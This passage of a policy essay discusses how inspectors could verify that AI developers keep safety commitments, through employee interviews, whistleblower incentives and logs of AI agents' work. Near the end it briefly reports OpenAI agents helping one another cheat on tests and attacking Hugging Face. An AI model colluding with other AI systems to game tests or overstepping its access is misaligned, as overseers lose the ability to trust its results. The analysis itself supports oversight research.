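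A developer might leave a troublesome engineer off the list, or send someone else to impersonate her. The inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask each visitor questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. The deception would also be risky for the company, because anyone involved could reveal it at the next visit.

#### Giving employees something to check

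Employees would also check what the developer declares about their work, which could expose a violation they hadn't recognised. Suppose the developer declares that it finished testing model M for sabotage on 1 March and gave researchers access on 2 March. An evaluator who remembers that the test ended on 4 March would notice the mistake, even if she had never read the safety framework.

Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this without revealing secrets to the inspectors. The developer puts its declarations on one computer, including sensitive ones such as training code and how it divided its computing power among projects. The employee reads them in a room with a company representative and an inspector, who both sit where they can't see the screen. The company representative makes sure nobody copies anything. The inspectors can take away only a hash of the files, which they use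 to confirm that the company has made the same claims elsewhere.

Asking direct questions also makes the lack of a report more informative. An employee who knows about a skipped test can now conceal it by doing nothing, but in an interview she would have to lie to an official. Some people who would never contact a regulator would probably be unwilling to do that, and others would lie badly. If 40 people who worked on M each say in an interview that the test finished on time, that is far better evidence that it did than if the same 40 had merely never contacted anyone.

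#### Limiting what employees may reveal

Developers would resist the programme if they thought it would leak their technology. The inspectors and the developer would therefore agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and explain where to look for evidence, but couldn't hand over models, data or code. They would also agree on what the inspectors may ask, so that the developer could later find out from its employees whether an inspector had tried to learn trade secrets.

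This last safeguard needs care, because a manager who is allowed to ask "What did they want to know?" can easily go on to ask "What did you tell them?" A law creating such a programme should forbid the second question.

Under OpenAI's current agreement with Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it. The agreement would not allow the kind of contact in the proposed programme, where the company wouldn't know which of its employees had reported a problem.

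#### Reasons to speak

Besides financial rewards, Baker and colleagues suggest training, tests of whether staff know the rules, and hiring practices and workplace norms that favour reporting. Political and company leaders could also say publicly that whistleblowing is legitimate and valuable. For agreements between countries, they suggest offering asylum to whistleblowers who can't safely go home. Asylum deserves some suspicion as an incentive, because Curveball may have lied to get it.

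It is hard to say how much these measures would achieve. If 30 people know about a violation and the programme raises each person's yearly chance of disclosing it from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that it comes out within two years rises from 6% to 41%. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance of a violation could then lower that estimate to about 20% after two years of silence, compared with 29% without the programme. Silence would be meaningfully better evidence that the developer kept its promise, but still far from proof.

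A regulator could measure the effect by arranging with a developer's board to put a few deliberate errors into the declarations, such as a wrong date for a test, and counting how many employees point them out. The count would be a better measure of whether employees notice mistakes than of whether they would report a boss, but it would give the regulator at least one figure from AI developers rather than from another industry.

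### Small groups of loyal people

The obvious way to defeat the programme is to tell very few people about the violation. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined violator might divide the work so finely and choose such loyal staff that everyone who knew would lie. They aren't sure that rewards or protection would overcome this.

The numbers support their doubts. If three managers know a secret, each would need about a one-in-three chance of disclosing it every year for the detection rate over two years to reach 90%. No plausible reward would make senior managers that likely to disclose it, especially if they own stock in the company and would share the blame.

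This kind of secrecy is harder to maintain for a violation that takes many people, such as a hidden training run, because any of them might talk. Each additional check forces the violator to involve more people. If inspectors also attached monitoring devices to the chips, for example, the company would need specialists who could get around the devices. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors might be able to speak to a good share of them.

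Two executives can agree to skip a safety review without involving any specialists. The programme would help most if the safety framework made more people responsible for each decision, for example by requiring the head of testing to sign a dated statement before every release. The executives would then have to persuade that person to sign a false statement or leave an obvious gap in the records.

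Interviews might catch a few people who intended to lie, because accomplices who invent a story have to keep their accounts consistent. Better lie detectors would help inspectors, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them. Employers could also abuse them, by asking all staff whether they had ever spoken to a reporter.

### When AI agents replace the witnesses

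Every estimate so far assumes that people do the work. As AI systems take over more of the engineering and research, fewer people will see how a developer builds and tests its models. If the number who know about a violation falls from 287 to 30, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it per year, the chance of disclosure within two years drops from 85% to 41%.

Some people would remain even if AI did all the engineering. Baker and colleagues mention leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee AI systems in use. But most of these people are poorly placed to notice many broken promises. A technician who replaces cooling pumps may know that a data centre exists but can't tell whether anyone tested the model running in it. The leaders may have broken the promise themselves. The overseers may be better placed, but a developer that wanted fewer witnesses could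 cut their number and give efficiency as the reason.

In response, Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a rule requiring all AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could train this behaviour out of its models or never train it in, but someone would have to carry out that decision, and that person could report it.

Relying on AI witnesses would have serious problems, however. Copies of one model aren't independent witnesses, because whatever stops one from reporting will probably stop them all. They might also send regulators a flood of mistaken reports. Their record so far isn't encouraging either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been helping one another cheat on their tests.

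Automation does help investigators in one way, because agents leave written records like those METR's researchers read after that attack. A future inspector may rely much less on what an engineer remembers and much more on logs. But the developer holds the logs and decides how long to keep them, unless the law says otherwise. A duty to preserve what AI agents write while they build and test models would become more valuable as there are fewer human witnesses.

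### Proposals for agreements between countries

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident about insiders than Baker and colleagues are, and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They point out that both have strong precedents, and that insiders can confirm or deny many kinds of claim, including those about models, developers' work and chip production. That breadth is an advantage, but a method that applies to every kind of violation can still catch only a small share of them.

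Scher and Thiergart's report is about how governments such as those of the United States and China could check on each other. It covers three aims: locating AI chips, making sure that known chips aren't being used for a forbidden training run, and confirming that safety test results are authentic. For the first, inspectors could begin almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Many of the more sophisticated methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them.

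The third aim is closest to the promises companies make. A country that receives another's test results needs to know that the tests were good, that nobody interfered with them, and that the model tested is the one in use. Special hardware could eventually confirm that the tested and deployed models are identical without revealing either, though existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a hostile government. An engineer who prepared the model for testing could tell inspectors today whether the two match, if she were willing and they had a way to reach her.

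Scher and Thiergart also consider AI systems that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think a few years of serious research could probably achieve this for the systems of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would require solving much the same problem as making those systems safe. A government therefore couldn't rely on AI witnesses to check an agreement about highly capable AI until researchers had largely solved the safety problem that made the agreement necessary.

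Many of these methods could also apply to regulation within one country, where inspectors would have an easier job. A company can fire and sue its employees, but it can't stop them from going to the attorney general.
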